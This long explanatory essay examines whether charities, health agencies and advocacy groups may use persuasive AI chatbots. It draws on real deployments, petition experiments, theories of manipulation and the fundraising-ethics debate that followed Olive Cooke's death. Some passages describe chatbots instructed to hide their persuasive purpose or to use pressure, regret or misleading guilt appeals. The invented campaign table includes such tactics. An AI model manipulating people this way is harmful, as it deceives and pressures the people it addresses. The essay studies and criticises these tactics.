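# Does a good cause justify using persuasive AI on the public?

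## Persuasive AI, manipulation and three example campaigns

Persuasive AI is an AI system, usually a chatbot, that an organization deploys to change what people believe or do. Businesses and election campaigns have clear reasons to want one. Charities, public health agencies and advocacy groups now run such systems too, to help people stop smoking, to raise money, or to get supporters to ring their legislators. The chatbots can be very good at this. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI moved people's attitudes 5.9 percentage points further than professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm did. (A percentage point is the plain difference between two percentages, so a rise from 20% to 30% is 10 points.)

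Unlike a company selling phones, these organizations have a good cause, meaning a sincere aim to benefit the person they address, other people, animals or the public. A group can have a good cause in this sense and still be wrong about what would help. Whether such a cause lets a persuader do things that would be wrong for the phone company is an old question about charities and governments. Chatbots make it more pressing because a single written instruction can now govern thousands of conversations at once.

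### Setting up a persuasive chatbot

To run a persuasive AI campaign, an organization needs a language model, a written instruction that gives the model its goal and tactics, a channel for reaching people, and some data about them. It can rent most of this. *Flows*, a set of help pages from Daisychain, a texting platform for organizers, shows how little work remains.

The organizer picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and types instructions in ordinary English. Daisychain's sample instructions tell the model to act as a community organizer inviting supporters to a climate rally. It should answer questions, explain why the city's energy plan matters and encourage people to come "without being pushy". If someone hesitates, it should offer more detail or ask what would help them decide. The conversations take place by text message and typically start when a supporter replies to a mass text.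 The model can read the standard and custom fields that the group has stored for that person, but not the staff's notes. If a supporter goes quiet after a question, the chatbot can wait, for example, half an hour and then send a reminder, up to a limit that the organizer sets. When a supporter agrees to one request, the chatbot can move on to a bigger one.

Instructions can also tell a chatbot to push much harder. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the welfare of pigs. The instructions told every persuading chatbot to win the signature without revealing its persuasive intent. In the second of the two experiments, each chatbot also had a strategy. One led people to imagine how they would regret doing nothing. Another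 asked for increasing commitment, starting with shared values and ending with an explicit pledge, and another stuck to facts about the issue. Overall, these chatbots raised signing by 19.7 percentage points over a control group. Some of the models came from the same two companies that supply Daisychain. The difference between a friendly organizer and a high-pressure one is a few paragraphs of instructions that the person chatting does not see.

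### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

In *DH announces latest smoking situation in Hong Kong* (2026), the Hong Kong Department of Health introduced "Chat to Quit", a free pilot chatbot that it runs with the University of Hong Kong's School of Nursing. Smokers who want to quit scan a QR code to use it. The AI fits its counselling to their smoking history and their preferences about quitting, offers emotional support, and lets them practise turning down a cigarette. It also refers those who want a human counsellor, medication or acupuncture to those services. Because its users already want to stop, this is about as gentle a use of persuasive AI as there is.

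The Patients Union, an American group that organizes patients to change the healthcare system, tried a texting chatbot named Luca. The account comes from a partner organization, in the Center for Artistic Activism's *6 ways progressive movements are using values aligned AI*. Luca texted low- and middle-income people in Republican-leaning states as soon as they signed up, on the theory that motivation peaks then. People knew they were texting with a bot. Of those it reached, 57% committed to calling their legislators and 59% shared personal stories. The Center mentions no control group, and people who committed to calling may not have called, so the figures don't show how many calls Luca added.

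Fundraisers have used AI both to ask for donations and simply to take them. The Chronicle of Philanthropy, in *Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans?* (2025), reported on an avatar, openly identified as AI, that sends donors videos by text and email. It helped bring in $2 million across 50 institutions in less than a year. At the British anti-poverty charity Trussell, according to Civil Society's *UK's first donation made entirely through AI agent received by Trussell* (2026), a donor can ask an AI assistant about the charity's work, choose an amount, and give bank details for a direct debit, all in one conversation. This assistant barely counts as persuasive AI, because it processes gifts that people have more or less decided to make. It is hard to tell how many charities use AI more persuasively than this. James, in *New guidance to support charities using AI in fundraising*, puts the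 share of charities using AI at 76% in 2025, up from 61% a year earlier, but that includes all uses of AI.

In an election, the cause itself is in dispute. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that before the state's 2026 Supreme Court election, the groups Defend Our Courts and Convos ran a chatbot that texted voters, offering to answer questions about the liberal candidate Chris Taylor's record "and why it matters". The groups said they wanted to help voters make an informed decision. The station's reporter described the chatbot as working "with an eye toward helping Taylor".

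The Wisconsin texts also show that an organization can disclose that it is using an AI without disclosing the AI's purpose. Full disclosure means telling people three things: that they are dealing with an AI, who runs it, and what it is trying to get them to do. The lines that the station quoted told voters that a "virtual assistant" was writing, but left them to infer that its purpose was to win their votes for Taylor. Daisychain similarly recommends saying in the first message that a chatbot is writing. In the petition experiments, people knew that they were talking to an AI but learned its purpose only in a debriefing.

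### Persuasion and mobilization

Persuasion is influence aimed at a particular belief or action, whether through honest argument or dirty tricks. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use the word this way, to cover both rational persuasion, which offers reasons, and manipulation. They concede that the two are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body.

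The same researchers separate the process of persuasion from its outcome. A parent persuaded only by sound reasons to serve a nutritious meal may still harm a child who has an allergy nobody knew about. A charity cannot answer a charge of manipulation just by pointing to its good cause, because the charge concerns the process and a good cause is a claim about outcomes.

Mobilization is getting people to act, often people who already agree but have not got round to it. Researchers who study it need two measures: the attitude effect, which is the change in what people say they think compared with a control group, and the behaviour effect, which is the change in what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their chatbots changed attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the petition, and changed signing mainly among people who had. A petition chatbot may therefore work mostly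 by getting sympathizers to sign. Prompting sympathizers to act is often more innocent than changing minds. Daisychain's scheduling tool, for instance, asks a supporter to pick a day for visiting a congressional office and texts a reminder that morning. But a person can agree with a cause and still have decided, for their own reasons, not to sign a petition, and an organization can push that person as unfairly as it can push an opponent.

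### What makes influence manipulative

The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories of manipulation into three families, none of which accounts for every clear case.

On one view, manipulation bypasses reason. The clearest example is the subliminal advertisement of popular imagination, in which a flashed "Drink Coke" sends people to the counter without any thought. Hardly any real tactic bypasses reason so completely, so defenders of this view often define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is unaware of and could not easily notice. A chatbot instructed to conceal its purpose fits that definition well. A teenager nagging for a new phone does not, because nagging isn't hidden, yet people ordinarily count it as manipulation. Widening the definition to cover every non-rational influence creates the reverse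 problem of including too much. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may tell a smoker nothing new and work entirely on the emotions, but they are not obviously manipulative. The choice of definition therefore matters to any health agency that uses them.

According to the trickery account, a manipulator induces a faulty state of mind: a false belief, an emotion that does not fit the facts, or attention to something irrelevant. The standard example is Iago, who talks Othello into baseless jealousy. The philosopher Michael Klenk gives counterexamples in *Interpersonal Manipulation*. In one, a husband tells his wife to eat the lunch he has cooked or he will hurt himself. She can give in without believing anything false. In another, a politician who cares nothing for the environment gives voters good arguments for protecting it, solely to win their votes. The voters reason well and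 elect the politician, but Klenk still thinks they were manipulated.

Not everyone will agree, since "hypocrite" seems to describe that politician equally well. But the case leads Klenk to a theory of manipulation as negligent influence, in which the manipulator chooses a method without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. A charity that chose its chatbot's tactics by conversion rate alone would fit that description even if every sentence the chatbot sent were true.

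The remaining theories treat manipulation as pressure that falls between rational persuasion and coercion. The bioethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a patient who takes a drug, unconvinced but intimidated, because the doctor has made clear that he or she will be upset by a refusal. Iago is a counterexample, because he can mislead Othello without attaching any penalty to refusal. Most writers who discuss manipulative pressure accept this and claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate. Even that claim may be too broad, because someone who keeps offering sound arguments after being told to stop is applying pressure, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing a related theory, says that such a person is not manipulating.

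Robert Noggle, who developed the trickery account, has since tried to connect trickery and pressure by arguing that both work through mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty belief or feeling, and pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement. Others doubt that any definition will succeed. For practical purposes, manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reason, tricks them into a mistake, or pressures them without amounting to coercion, and theorists disagree about which of these is central. The disagreement affects how to judge actual instructions. The petition experiment's ladder of commitments hides no facts about the petition and need not create a false belief, so the best case against it is that it pressures people. The best case against the order to conceal persuasive intent, which puts no pressure on anyone, is that the influence is hidden.

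### Three invented campaigns

The following campaigns are fictional, though real deployments and experiments resemble each of them. All three organizations are sincere.

| | Stop-smoking chatbot | Donation chatbot | Petition chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A regional health agency | A charity that buys mosquito nets | A tenants' advocacy group |
| Whom it texts | Smokers on the lists of local clinics | People who have given before | Residents who answered a housing survey |
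| What it asks for | A date for quitting | A monthly gift | A signature in favour of a rent cap |
| What it knows | Smoking history, failed attempts, family | Past gifts, family | Rent, survey answers |
| Who should benefit | The smoker | Families exposed to malaria | Tenants, according to supporters; hardly anyone, according to opponents |
| Its most doubtful tactic | At the hour when cravings are worst, it asks the smoker to picture a daughter growing up without a parent | It describes a named child who will sleep unprotected tonight without this gift, though gifts go into a general fund | It collects several easy agreements and then presents signing as the only consistent next step |

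The health agency has the simplest defence, because the person its chatbot frightens may live longer as a result. That defence is incomplete. If manipulation were wrong only because it harms its target, manipulating people for their own good would never be wrong at all, which most people find hard to believe. Still, the smoker can later judge the whole exchange by his or her own interests. If the smoker already wanted to quit, the agency can also say that it helped the smoker act on that choice.

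The charity cannot give the donor that answer, because the donor bears the cost and the beneficiary, the person or animal the charity exists to help, is someone else. The charity has to argue that one person's interests can justify manipulating another. Philosophers accept some arguments of this form, but their favourite example is manipulating a terrorist, whose own wrongdoing may be part of what makes the manipulation acceptable. A past donor deciding whether to give again has done nothing comparable. In the charity's favour, the stakes are high and the benefit of a mosquito net is not seriously in doubt.

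People disagree about whether the rent cap would be beneficial. Supporters expect lower rents, while opponents expect landlords to let fewer homes. The tenants' group cannot appeal to the good its petition will do without assuming that its side is right, and a landlords' association could run the same chatbot just as sincerely for the opposite petition. Pressuring people to sign also does a harm that is absent from the smoker's case, because politicians read a petition as evidence of what residents want, and signatures obtained by pressure are poor evidence of that.

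### Three meanings of "license"

People who hold that a good cause licenses hard persuasion may be making any of three claims, and the arguments for them are different.

They may mean that the cause makes the act non-manipulative. Guilt gives this idea some support. If someone is about to do something seriously immoral, making them feel guilty may not be manipulation, and the trickery account can explain why, because the guilt fits the facts. The mosquito-net charity could similarly argue that a comfortable person ought to feel uneasy about a preventable death. But this argument works only when the feeling fits the facts. It doesn't apply to the story about the named child, because that story misrepresents where the money goes.

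Others grant that the act is manipulative but claim that the cause justifies it. The usual example is an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden. Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences, but they explain the exceptions in two ways. If manipulation is wrong "pro tanto", it always counts against an act, but saving lives can outweigh it. If it is wrong only "prima facie", it is presumed wrong, but in some situations that presumption fails and the manipulation doesn't count against the act at all.

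The difference has practical bite. On the pro tanto view the interrogator should still prefer an honest method if one would work, and a charity would have to ask whether a plain appeal could have raised the money. On the prima facie view, once the presumption has gone, nobody needs to ask. The Encyclopedia's case of an abusive relationship tells somewhat in favour of the stricter reading. A woman has decided to leave her partner and is tempted to return, and a friend manipulates her into holding to her decision. It is plausible that the friend did right on balance, and also that an honest way of helping her would have been better. (Anyone who defines manipulation as wrongful influence cannot speak of justified manipulation at all, and has to fight the whole dispute over whether the act was manipulative.)

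The last claim is that the cause removes a duty, such as the duty of disclosure. A health agency might reason that smokers talk more freely if they think a nurse is texting, and that their health matters more than knowing who is texting them. Whether the agency may hide this is a separate question from whether the chatbot manipulates people in the rest of the conversation. The chatbot could give only sound medical reasons and still wrong people by posing as a nurse, or it could disclose everything about itself and then nag them for two weeks. An argument that the stakes justify a frightening message therefore does not show that the agency may hide who or what is sending it.

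### Four positions

One view is that the cause can justify some manipulation, because a charity's staff owe real effort to the people it serves, and some of those people will be harmed if the staff decline to use a forceful chatbot that would raise money for more nets. A second view is that a health agency may use some of the cigarette companies' own methods against them. T. M. Wilkinson's term "counter-manipulation" refers to manipulative messages that oppose manipulation already at work, such as tobacco marketing. A third view, opposed to both, is that the same rules bind every persuader, so the smoker, the donor and the resident are each entitled to make up their own minds, however good the chatbot owner's intentions. The last view is that the defence depends on what the person already wants. A chatbot that helps smokers do what they have been meaning to do, perhaps with a nudge (a change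 in how a choice is presented that steers people without removing options or changing costs much), may be serving their judgement. That defence is strongest for the health agency, is available to the charity when a donor already meant to give, and is not available to the tenants' group when a resident has never wanted a rent cap.

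## The case from duty to the people a charity serves

British fundraisers argued bitterly in public about putting pressure on donors long before chatbots could text them. The argument began in May 2015, when Olive Cooke, a 92-year-old from Bristol who had sold poppies for the Royal British Legion for 76 years, took her own life. Newspapers blamed begging letters from charities. People usually, and rightly, tell the story as a warning against pushy charities. But it also led to the fullest defence of fundraisers who press donors, because two people who studied the reforms that followed concluded that the reformers had forgotten the people the money was for.

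### Olive Cooke and the reforms

The Fundraising Standards Board, the industry's own regulator, asked charities what they had sent Mrs Olive Cooke. According to its *FRSB Investigation into Charity Fundraising Practices instigated by Mrs Olive Cooke's case* (2016), 1,442 charities answered, of which 99 held her details and 88 had received gifts from her. Their mailings to her rose from 119 in 2000 to 466 in 2014. Mrs Cooke had told a local newspaper that she once got 267 charity letters in a month, so the board estimated that it had counted only about a sixth of the total. The figure of about 3,000 requests in a year comes from that estimate.

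Few of the 99 charities wrote to her excessively. On average each sent fewer than six items a year, and none could see how many others were writing. But 24 had passed her details on, 70 had obtained them from a third party, and only 14 included a tick box in every mailing so that she could stop the letters.

The inquest into her death heard about depression and insomnia, and nobody there mentioned charities, according to the BBC's *Olive Cooke inquest*. The common claim that the coroner found no link between the letters and her death therefore slightly overstates what happened. Her family did not blame the charities for her death, but her son-in-law said the charities had taken advantage of an older woman who found it hard to say no to anybody and who had 27 direct debits to them.

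A review chaired by Sir Stuart Etherington proposed a tougher regulator and a service through which people could opt out of fundraising appeals (Lake, 2015, *Fundraising self-regulation review recommends replacing FRSB and creating ‘Fundraising Preference Service’*). It also proposed that the Institute of Fundraising, the profession's own body, should stop writing the Code of Fundraising Practice. The new Fundraising Regulator opened in July 2016 and took over the code. By then the Institute had changed the code to remove a phrase that allowed "reasonable persuasion", ban "undue pressure" and require callers to hang up when asked.

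### The duty to ask

Ian MacQuillin runs Rogare, a British think tank on fundraising, and Adrian Sargeant is a fundraising scholar. In *Fundraising Ethics*, MacQuillin and Sargeant (2018) accept that fundraising had a lot to clean up, and they do not defend what happened to Mrs Cooke. But they object that regulators, and nearly everyone who had written on the ethics of fundraising, discussed what fundraisers owe to donors and left out what they owe to beneficiaries. Sargeant estimated that the reforms as first drafted could have cost charities a fifth of their voluntary income.

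The omission is easy to understand. In the three weeks after the news of Mrs Cooke's death, the Fundraising Standards Board received 384 complaints about fundraising. A family that goes without a mosquito net because a charity in London has stopped telephoning people will never know that this is the reason, and has no regulator to complain to. A system that responds to complaints will therefore gradually reduce how much charities ask for, whether or not that is right.

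MacQuillin and Sargeant's remedy is a theory they call rights-balancing fundraising ethics. It holds that fundraising is ethical when it balances the fundraiser's duty to seek support on behalf of beneficiaries with the relevant rights of donors, chiefly the right to be free of undue pressure. A fundraiser who never upsets anyone, and so leaves the charity short of money, may have failed ethically as well as professionally. They insist that the theory doesn't justify everything that raises more money.

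The theory is most persuasive when a charity gives up a great deal of income to spare donors very little. *Fundraising ethics* (MacQuillin, 2019) gives the example of many British charities that decided, around New Year 2017, to write to or phone only those donors who had expressly agreed to it. The data protection regulator had intervened, but the law did not require this. The charities then lost touch with many supporters who had not given that consent, and some forecast losses in the tens of millions of pounds. An unanswered form is weak evidence that a donor wants to hear nothing more, and it is hard to see why a charity should ignore the services that the money would have bought.

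The same reasoning supports using a forceful donation chatbot. If staff reject one because they find it distasteful, and the charity raises less money as a result, other people go without nets because of the staff's scruples. Mild discomfort among well-off people is a poor reason to buy fewer nets.

### Rival theories

MacQuillin and Sargeant compare their theory with others they derive from earlier writing on fundraising. They test each theory on whether a fundraiser should ever make a donor feel guilty about refusing.

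| Theory | Fundraising is ethical when it ... | Guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Trustism | protects public trust in fundraising | No, because it damages trust over time |
| Donorcentrism, for the sake of income | puts the donor first and so raises the most money in the long run | No, because donors give less later |
| Donorcentrism, as a principle | puts the donor first, whatever that raises | No, because it is a wrong way to treat people |
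| Service of philanthropy | brings meaning to the donor's giving | No, because pressure destroys the meaning |
| Rights balancing | balances the duty to ask with donors' rights | Possibly, for instance in an emergency appeal |

MacQuillin (2016) describes another rival, the relationship-management view, in *Rights Stuff*, an earlier statement of the theory. On this view, fundraising is ethical when communication runs both ways, so that the charity and its supporters adapt to each other. Later writers build on the ethics of care, which starts from relationships and the wellbeing of the people in them. Willey and Owen (2023), in *Ethics of Care as a theory of normative fundraising ethics*, argue that earlier frameworks failed to consider the full range of relationships that fundraising involves. A view like theirs can give considerable weight to beneficiaries.

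The contrast in the table is less stark than it looks. Trustism and the income-focused kind of donorcentrism both protect a charity's future income, which its beneficiaries will depend on. Both theories rest on the assumption that treating donors well will serve beneficiaries too. MacQuillin and Sargeant list both as compatible with rights balancing. Whether they conflict with rights balancing over a particular guilt-inducing appeal depends largely on whether the appeal loses more in later gifts and goodwill than it brings in now.

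Defenders of rights balancing disagree more deeply with people who put the donor first on principle, and with the service-of-philanthropy school. For both groups, a charity that raises more by making donors miserable has done wrong, even if the extra money lasts. Defenders of rights balancing therefore need to argue that the donor's interests can sometimes be outweighed.

### Is a little manipulation cheap?

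The most direct argument comes from consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. It usually starts with Peter Singer's 1972 example of a child drowning in a pond, whom any passer-by ought to save, even at considerable sacrifice. In *Moral limits on the demands of beneficence?*, Richard Arneson sets out the principle Singer drew from it, that people ought to prevent something significantly bad if they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. Singer thought that affluent people are in the same position toward the distant poor as the passer-by is toward the child.

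Nobody would object much to a bystander who shamed a reluctant passer-by into the pond. If refusing to give is like walking past, then a fundraiser who shames a donor is doing the same service. The argument needs four premises:

- The donor ought to give, or at least the gift would do far more good than it costs the donor.
- The pressure brings in money that beneficiaries would not otherwise get.
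- The harm is small, even after adding up everyone who feels the pressure.
- No honest appeal would do nearly as well.

**The donor ought to give.** Many philosophers think that Singer asks too much, but this objection has little force against a single request for a few pounds a month. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* says most people agree that ordinary morality does not demand severe sacrifice, and a few pounds a month is not a severe sacrifice for most people.

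A better reply is that a duty to give leaves donors to choose when to give, how much and to whom. Philosophers call such a duty imperfect, unlike a perfect duty such as repaying a debt, which allows no such choice. Von Oldenburg-Ruehle, Engelen and Archer (2021), in *Nudging Charitable Giving*, argue that nudges are permissible for perfect duties even when they violate autonomy. For imperfect duties they make the weaker claim that nudging can be the best available strategy, and they set out conditions under which nudging donors is wrong. Their argument defends only nudges, so it does not justify lying to donors or pressing them until they give in.

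A defender of Singer can answer that having helped someone last week doesn't entitle anyone to walk past a drowning child today. That seems right about a person who gives nothing to anyone, but it is much less convincing about a donor who supports a hospice and would rather not buy bed nets as well. The argument from duty therefore justifies pressing hardest on people who give nothing, and they are the people charities are least likely to contact. Fundraisers write to people who have given before, because they are more likely to give again. Mrs Cooke supported at least 88 charities, and had met her duty to give on almost any view of it.

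A consequentialist can argue from the good the gift would do rather than from duty. It then doesn't matter whether the donor has already done enough, because a bed net for a child who would otherwise sleep without one outweighs an unpleasant ten minutes for the donor.

**The pressure brings in extra money.** In this version, the deaths prevented have to be weighed against the pressure on everyone approached. To use invented numbers, suppose that £4,000 worth of nets prevents one death, each donor gives £10 a month for a year, and a forceful script raises sign-ups from 10 to 12 in every 100 people. The two extra donors bring in £240, so the charity has to press about 1,670 people to prevent one death. About 200 of them will sign up, including about 167 who would have done so without the pressure.

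Many people would accept 1,670 uncomfortable conversations to save a life, so the argument holds so far, but it is fragile. If half of the extra money would otherwise have gone to equally good charities, the number of conversations needed to save a life doubles. If a fifth of the 167 willing donors resent the pressure and cancel after six months, the charity loses half of what it gained. The comparison is therefore between a life and a few thousand people's experience of being pressured. A charity can't make that comparison from its sign-up rate alone, because the result could depend on how many donors cancel.

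The Cooke case is the best evidence against the premise that the total harm is small. Each charity could truthfully say that its half a dozen letters a year did no harm, but her family said the letters together left her distressed and overwhelmed. Etherington told Civil Society that the crisis was inevitable because no charity was thinking about the sector as a whole.

The pressure can also harm the people other charities serve. Public trust in British charities dropped sharply between 2014 and 2016. It has since recovered, with 57% of the public expressing high trust, according to Civil Society's *Protect public trust gains when using 'soft opt-in' powers* (2025). The fundraising scandals probably contributed to the fall, though the timing doesn't prove it. A strict consequentialist has to count these losses, even though a single charity has little incentive to do so.

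**No honest appeal would do nearly as well.** Few fundraisers who invoke the stakes have shown this for their own appeals. Hobbs (2017), in *Nudging Charitable Giving*, a different paper with the same main title, challenges the assumption that nudging people's behaviour is simpler and less morally troubling than changing their attitudes to global poverty. If Singer's argument is sound, a charity already has an honest way to persuade people, which is to put that argument to them. A chatbot can do this more fully than a leaflet because it can also answer the donor's objections for as long as the donor wants. Anyone who thinks manipulation always counts against an act would want a charity to try this before using shame.

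### Whose claim, and against whom?

Rights balancing need not rest on consequentialism, and its name suggests that it doesn't. Under this theory, beneficiaries have rights, as donors do. A right is always held against somebody, and UK Fundraising's *Rogare presents new theory of fundraising ethics* (2016) explains that both groups hold theirs against fundraisers.

If so, the family without a net has a claim on the charity's staff. That doesn't by itself give the family a claim on the retired teacher whom the staff are about to text. She made the family no promise and did not cause their danger, and thousands of other people could help instead. Similarly, a defence lawyer must work hard for a client, but that duty does not loosen the rules against bullying a witness. Beneficiaries can fairly complain about a fundraiser who is too timid to ask, but it is less clear that they can complain about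 one who refuses to deceive.

MacQuillin and Sargeant would probably reply that donors' rights are not fixed in advance. People have a right against *undue* pressure, which implies that some pressure is due, and the needs of beneficiaries help to decide how much. But nobody has said what "undue" means, as MacQuillin and Sargeant themselves point out. The English code of the time banned undue pressure, and a statement of principles from the Association of Fundraising Professionals, an American body, ruled out pressure altogether, but neither defined its terms. Read literally, the American rule puts a fundraiser at fault as soon as someone reports feeling pressured.

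When the Fundraising Regulator held focus groups in 2017, members of the public were fairly specific. They thought that a fundraiser applied undue pressure by:

- suggesting a high amount and not lowering it as the conversation went on
- bringing up the person's own life to provoke guilt
- failing to listen
- creating obvious urgency
- being aggressive or too much like a salesperson

MacQuillin and Sargeant answer that the public's view should not be the only one that counts, since it represents donors. That is fair, but either meaning of "undue" creates a problem for the theory. If "undue" means more pressure than the beneficiaries' needs can justify, the donor's right sets no independent limit, because that right shrinks whenever the need grows. If its meaning doesn't depend on need, some tactics are ruled out before any balancing begins, and the theory should specify which.

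A later version, in *Fundraising ethics* (MacQuillin, 2019), partly answers this by also requiring that the balance produce the best outcome for both sides and significantly harm neither. This at least protects a donor like Mrs Cooke from losing out to a large enough number of beneficiaries. It does less for a donor whom a charity deceives without harming, such as someone who gives £10 they can easily spare because of an untrue story.

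### The donation chatbot

Rights balancing clearly permits the invented mosquito-net charity to ask for its monthly gift, describe malaria plainly, and carry on when a donor feels bad about saying no. MacQuillin and Sargeant would accept guilt as a by-product of accurately describing a preventable death.

The chatbot's misleading story about a named child is a different case, because the code they discuss required fundraisers to tell the truth and not to exaggerate facts about beneficiaries. A rights balancer can treat honesty as one of the donor's relevant rights and reject the story, but the theory doesn't require this, since it neither lists nor ranks rights. Some real appeals come close to this one. Bovens (2018) considers an online campaign by the lending charity Kiva, which invited people to contribute to particular individuals' projects, many of which were already funded.

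Suppose the charity corrects the story. The chatbot now says that children in the district will sleep without nets this week and that gifts go wherever the need is greatest. It then tells a donor with a young daughter, "Imagine if she were one of them." Every word is accurate, but the focus groups would have called this undue pressure because it brings up the donor's own life to provoke guilt. Asked whether the appeal is justified, MacQuillin and Sargeant would answer "possibly", depending on how urgent it is, how much it raises and how donors take it. They concede that how to weight these factors needs more research.

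Refusals are also a problem for the theory. MacQuillin discusses a mother with a terminally ill child who tells a telephone fundraiser from a children's hospital that she doesn't want to talk, but doesn't ask the hospital never to call again. He concludes that the charity may sensitively contact her later, after assessing the risks, perhaps about a fund in her child's memory. He adds that it would also do nothing wrong by leaving her alone. His reasoning is humane, and it relies on a duty to do the donor some good as well as a duty to leave her in peace. A chatbot with a fundraising target could apply the duty to do good to nearly everyone who had said "not now", and so justify contacting them again.

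For everyday cases, MacQuillin recommends doing what the donor would probably want. One lost gift will do beneficiaries little or no harm. He thinks this rule of thumb fails for policies, where the losses can be large. A chatbot's instructions have features of both cases. Each donor has a private conversation, in which the rule seems right, but the same paragraph of instructions governs perhaps 50,000 conversations, and softening it might mean far fewer nets. The harm to donors also grows with scale, since a paragraph that puts too much pressure on them does so 50,000 times.

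### What fundraising ethicists have said about AI

A team led by the American fundraising consultant Cherian Koshy wrote Rogare's February 2024 research agenda on AI. *The Ethics of Using AI in Fundraising*, an excerpt from the agenda, warns that AI could worsen over-solicitation and intrusive tactics because it can automate finding donors, contacting them and asking for money. It also warns that AI could make emotional manipulation more effective and direct it disproportionately at disadvantaged or vulnerable people. The team sorts the issues into seven areas, including transparency, public trust and "identity disclosure".

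The agenda mostly raises questions and doesn't set a limit on how hard a chatbot may press. But one of its examples shows how a technical fix for one ethical problem can create others. In 2022 Furniture Bank, a charity in Toronto, used AI to make pictures of people in need instead of photographing real ones. The charity said that this protected its clients' dignity. Rogare's team asks whether it merely exposed new problems, and warns elsewhere that automated messages could stop communities from telling their own stories. So beneficiaries have an interest in how a charity asks for money as well as in how much it raises.

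Another question on the agenda is whether AI could itself resolve fundraising's dilemmas. In 2024 Rogare said, as quoted in Charity Times' *AI not ‘sufficiently sophisticated’ to make ethical fundraising decisions*, that AI did not yet have access to sufficiently sophisticated thinking about ethics and that people had to oversee it closely. Based on a survey of charities and fundraisers, a report announced by the University of York (2025) found that worries about ethics, data privacy and reliability were holding back their use of AI.

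Models have improved greatly since 2024, and a current one could probably discuss the mother's case about as well as most fundraisers. Much of the difficulty is theoretical, because rights balancing requires the fundraiser to judge each donor in context, and in a chatbot campaign no fundraiser is present when the donor hesitates. The staff can either settle the balance beforehand in a written instruction, which cannot account for a donor they have not met, or leave the chatbot to decide it during the conversation. If they leave it to the chatbot, the charity has to tell it how much weight to give a donor's discomfort relative to a net, and fundraising ethicists have not yet said how much that should be.

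## The case from an already manipulative environment

Another defence of forceful persuasion is that others are already manipulating the audience. Tobacco companies and rival campaigns use forceful methods, so an organization that sticks to plain argument may lose to them, and its restraint may not make anyone freer. Philosophers have developed versions of this defence for health advertising, political speeches and government campaigns.

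### Using tobacco's methods against tobacco

California's Department of Health Services paid for an advertisement set at a black-tie event. A glamorous man lights a cigarette as a beautiful woman walks towards him. The cigarette wilts, and she walks away. The same thing happens to three more men while a voiceover says medical researchers now believe cigarettes are a leading cause of impotence.

Wilkinson, in *Can Manipulative Health Campaigns Be Justified?*, gives several reasons for calling the advertisement manipulative. It plays on a widespread male fear and shows remarkably young victims. It also blurs the difference between a leading cause of impotence and a likely result of smoking. (Smoking could cause many of the cases of impotence even if most smokers never became impotent.)

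The California advertisement answered years of marketing that had made smoking look manly and sexy. Wilkinson compares it with a campaign that encourages breast screening through selective evidence, maternal guilt and sentimental appeals to family. As far as Wilkinson knows, nobody has successfully manipulated women into avoiding screening, so that campaign would bring manipulation into a decision that was free of it.

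Wilkinson thinks manipulation is wrong because it damages independence, the part of autonomy that means being free from other people's control. If tobacco marketing has already damaged a smoker's independence, a manipulative reply might do no further damage.

One possibility is that the advertisement might free smokers from the marketing's influence, which Wilkinson calls de-manipulation. It might jolt them into seeing that there is another side and thinking for themselves. It might also lead them to distrust everyone, make them warier in general, or add so much noise that they stop listening to anybody. The advertisement need not be fair to have any of these effects, and each leaves the smoker less under other people's control.

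The other possibility is substitution, in which the health agency replaces the tobacco company as the manipulator. Smokers throw away their cigarettes because they are now convinced that smoking is certain to make them impotent. This is harder to defend. Wilkinson argues that the smoker lacks independence whether or not the agency acts, so independence gives no reason to prefer either outcome. But the smoker is healthier if the agency acts, so its manipulation has the better result.

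### Conditions on the tie-break

Wilkinson thinks the argument holds only under certain conditions. De-manipulation, which would be better, must be unavailable. The gain in health must outweigh what people give up for it, since they also care about pleasure and cheap food. The agency's method must be no worse than its opponent's. Using a wordless cowboy to sell cigarettes is bad, for example, but lying about their health effects is worse. The long-run effects also matter. If the agency left people alone, they might eventually see through the marketing, and Wilkinson doubts that anyone knows whether counter-manipulation would speed that up or hinder it.

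Even with these conditions, the tie is doubtful. Independence comes in degrees, and a smoker who half believes in the cowboy but has also talked to a doctor still has some independence to lose. An advertisement also reaches people who smoke for reasons that have little to do with marketing, perhaps because their friends did. For them it resembles the breast-screening campaign. The tie-break is therefore more plausible as a claim about smokers on average than about any particular smoker.

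Wilkinson also considers the objection that two wrongs don't make a right. If manipulation is wrong because it is bad for its targets, counter-manipulation that meets the conditions escapes the objection. But if it is wrong because it fails to respect them, the tobacco company's disrespect does not excuse the agency's. Wilkinson sees some force in this objection, but answers that the wrong could perhaps be overridden when people end up healthier and no less autonomous. This reply replaces the original claim that the smoker loses nothing with the claim that a good result can justify a wrong, in which case the agency should first find out whether an honest campaign would work.

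### Falsehoods for a just cause

In politics, the argument is usually about competition. Bagg and Tranvik, in *An Adversarial Ethics of Campaigns and Elections*, describe the "arms races" that start when competitors gain from destructive tactics and nobody can punish them for it. If ethical candidates must follow strict norms of honesty that no one enforces, they have to quit or lose. Bagg and Tranvik would give candidates more freedom in their tactics, while still holding them to norms of social and political pluralism.

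In *Mobilizing Falsehoods*, Lepoutre (2024) agrees that opponents' tactics matter, because they can make a tactic necessary for a just cause to succeed. But a necessary tactic can still be wrong. Torture, for example, would remain wrong even if it improved the chances of winning a just war against soldiers who themselves tortured, because the moral harm would outweigh the benefits. Some philosophers also argue that people who deceive others lose their own right not to be deceived. At most, this would allow a campaign to deceive its rivals, but not the public, since most of them have deceived nobody.

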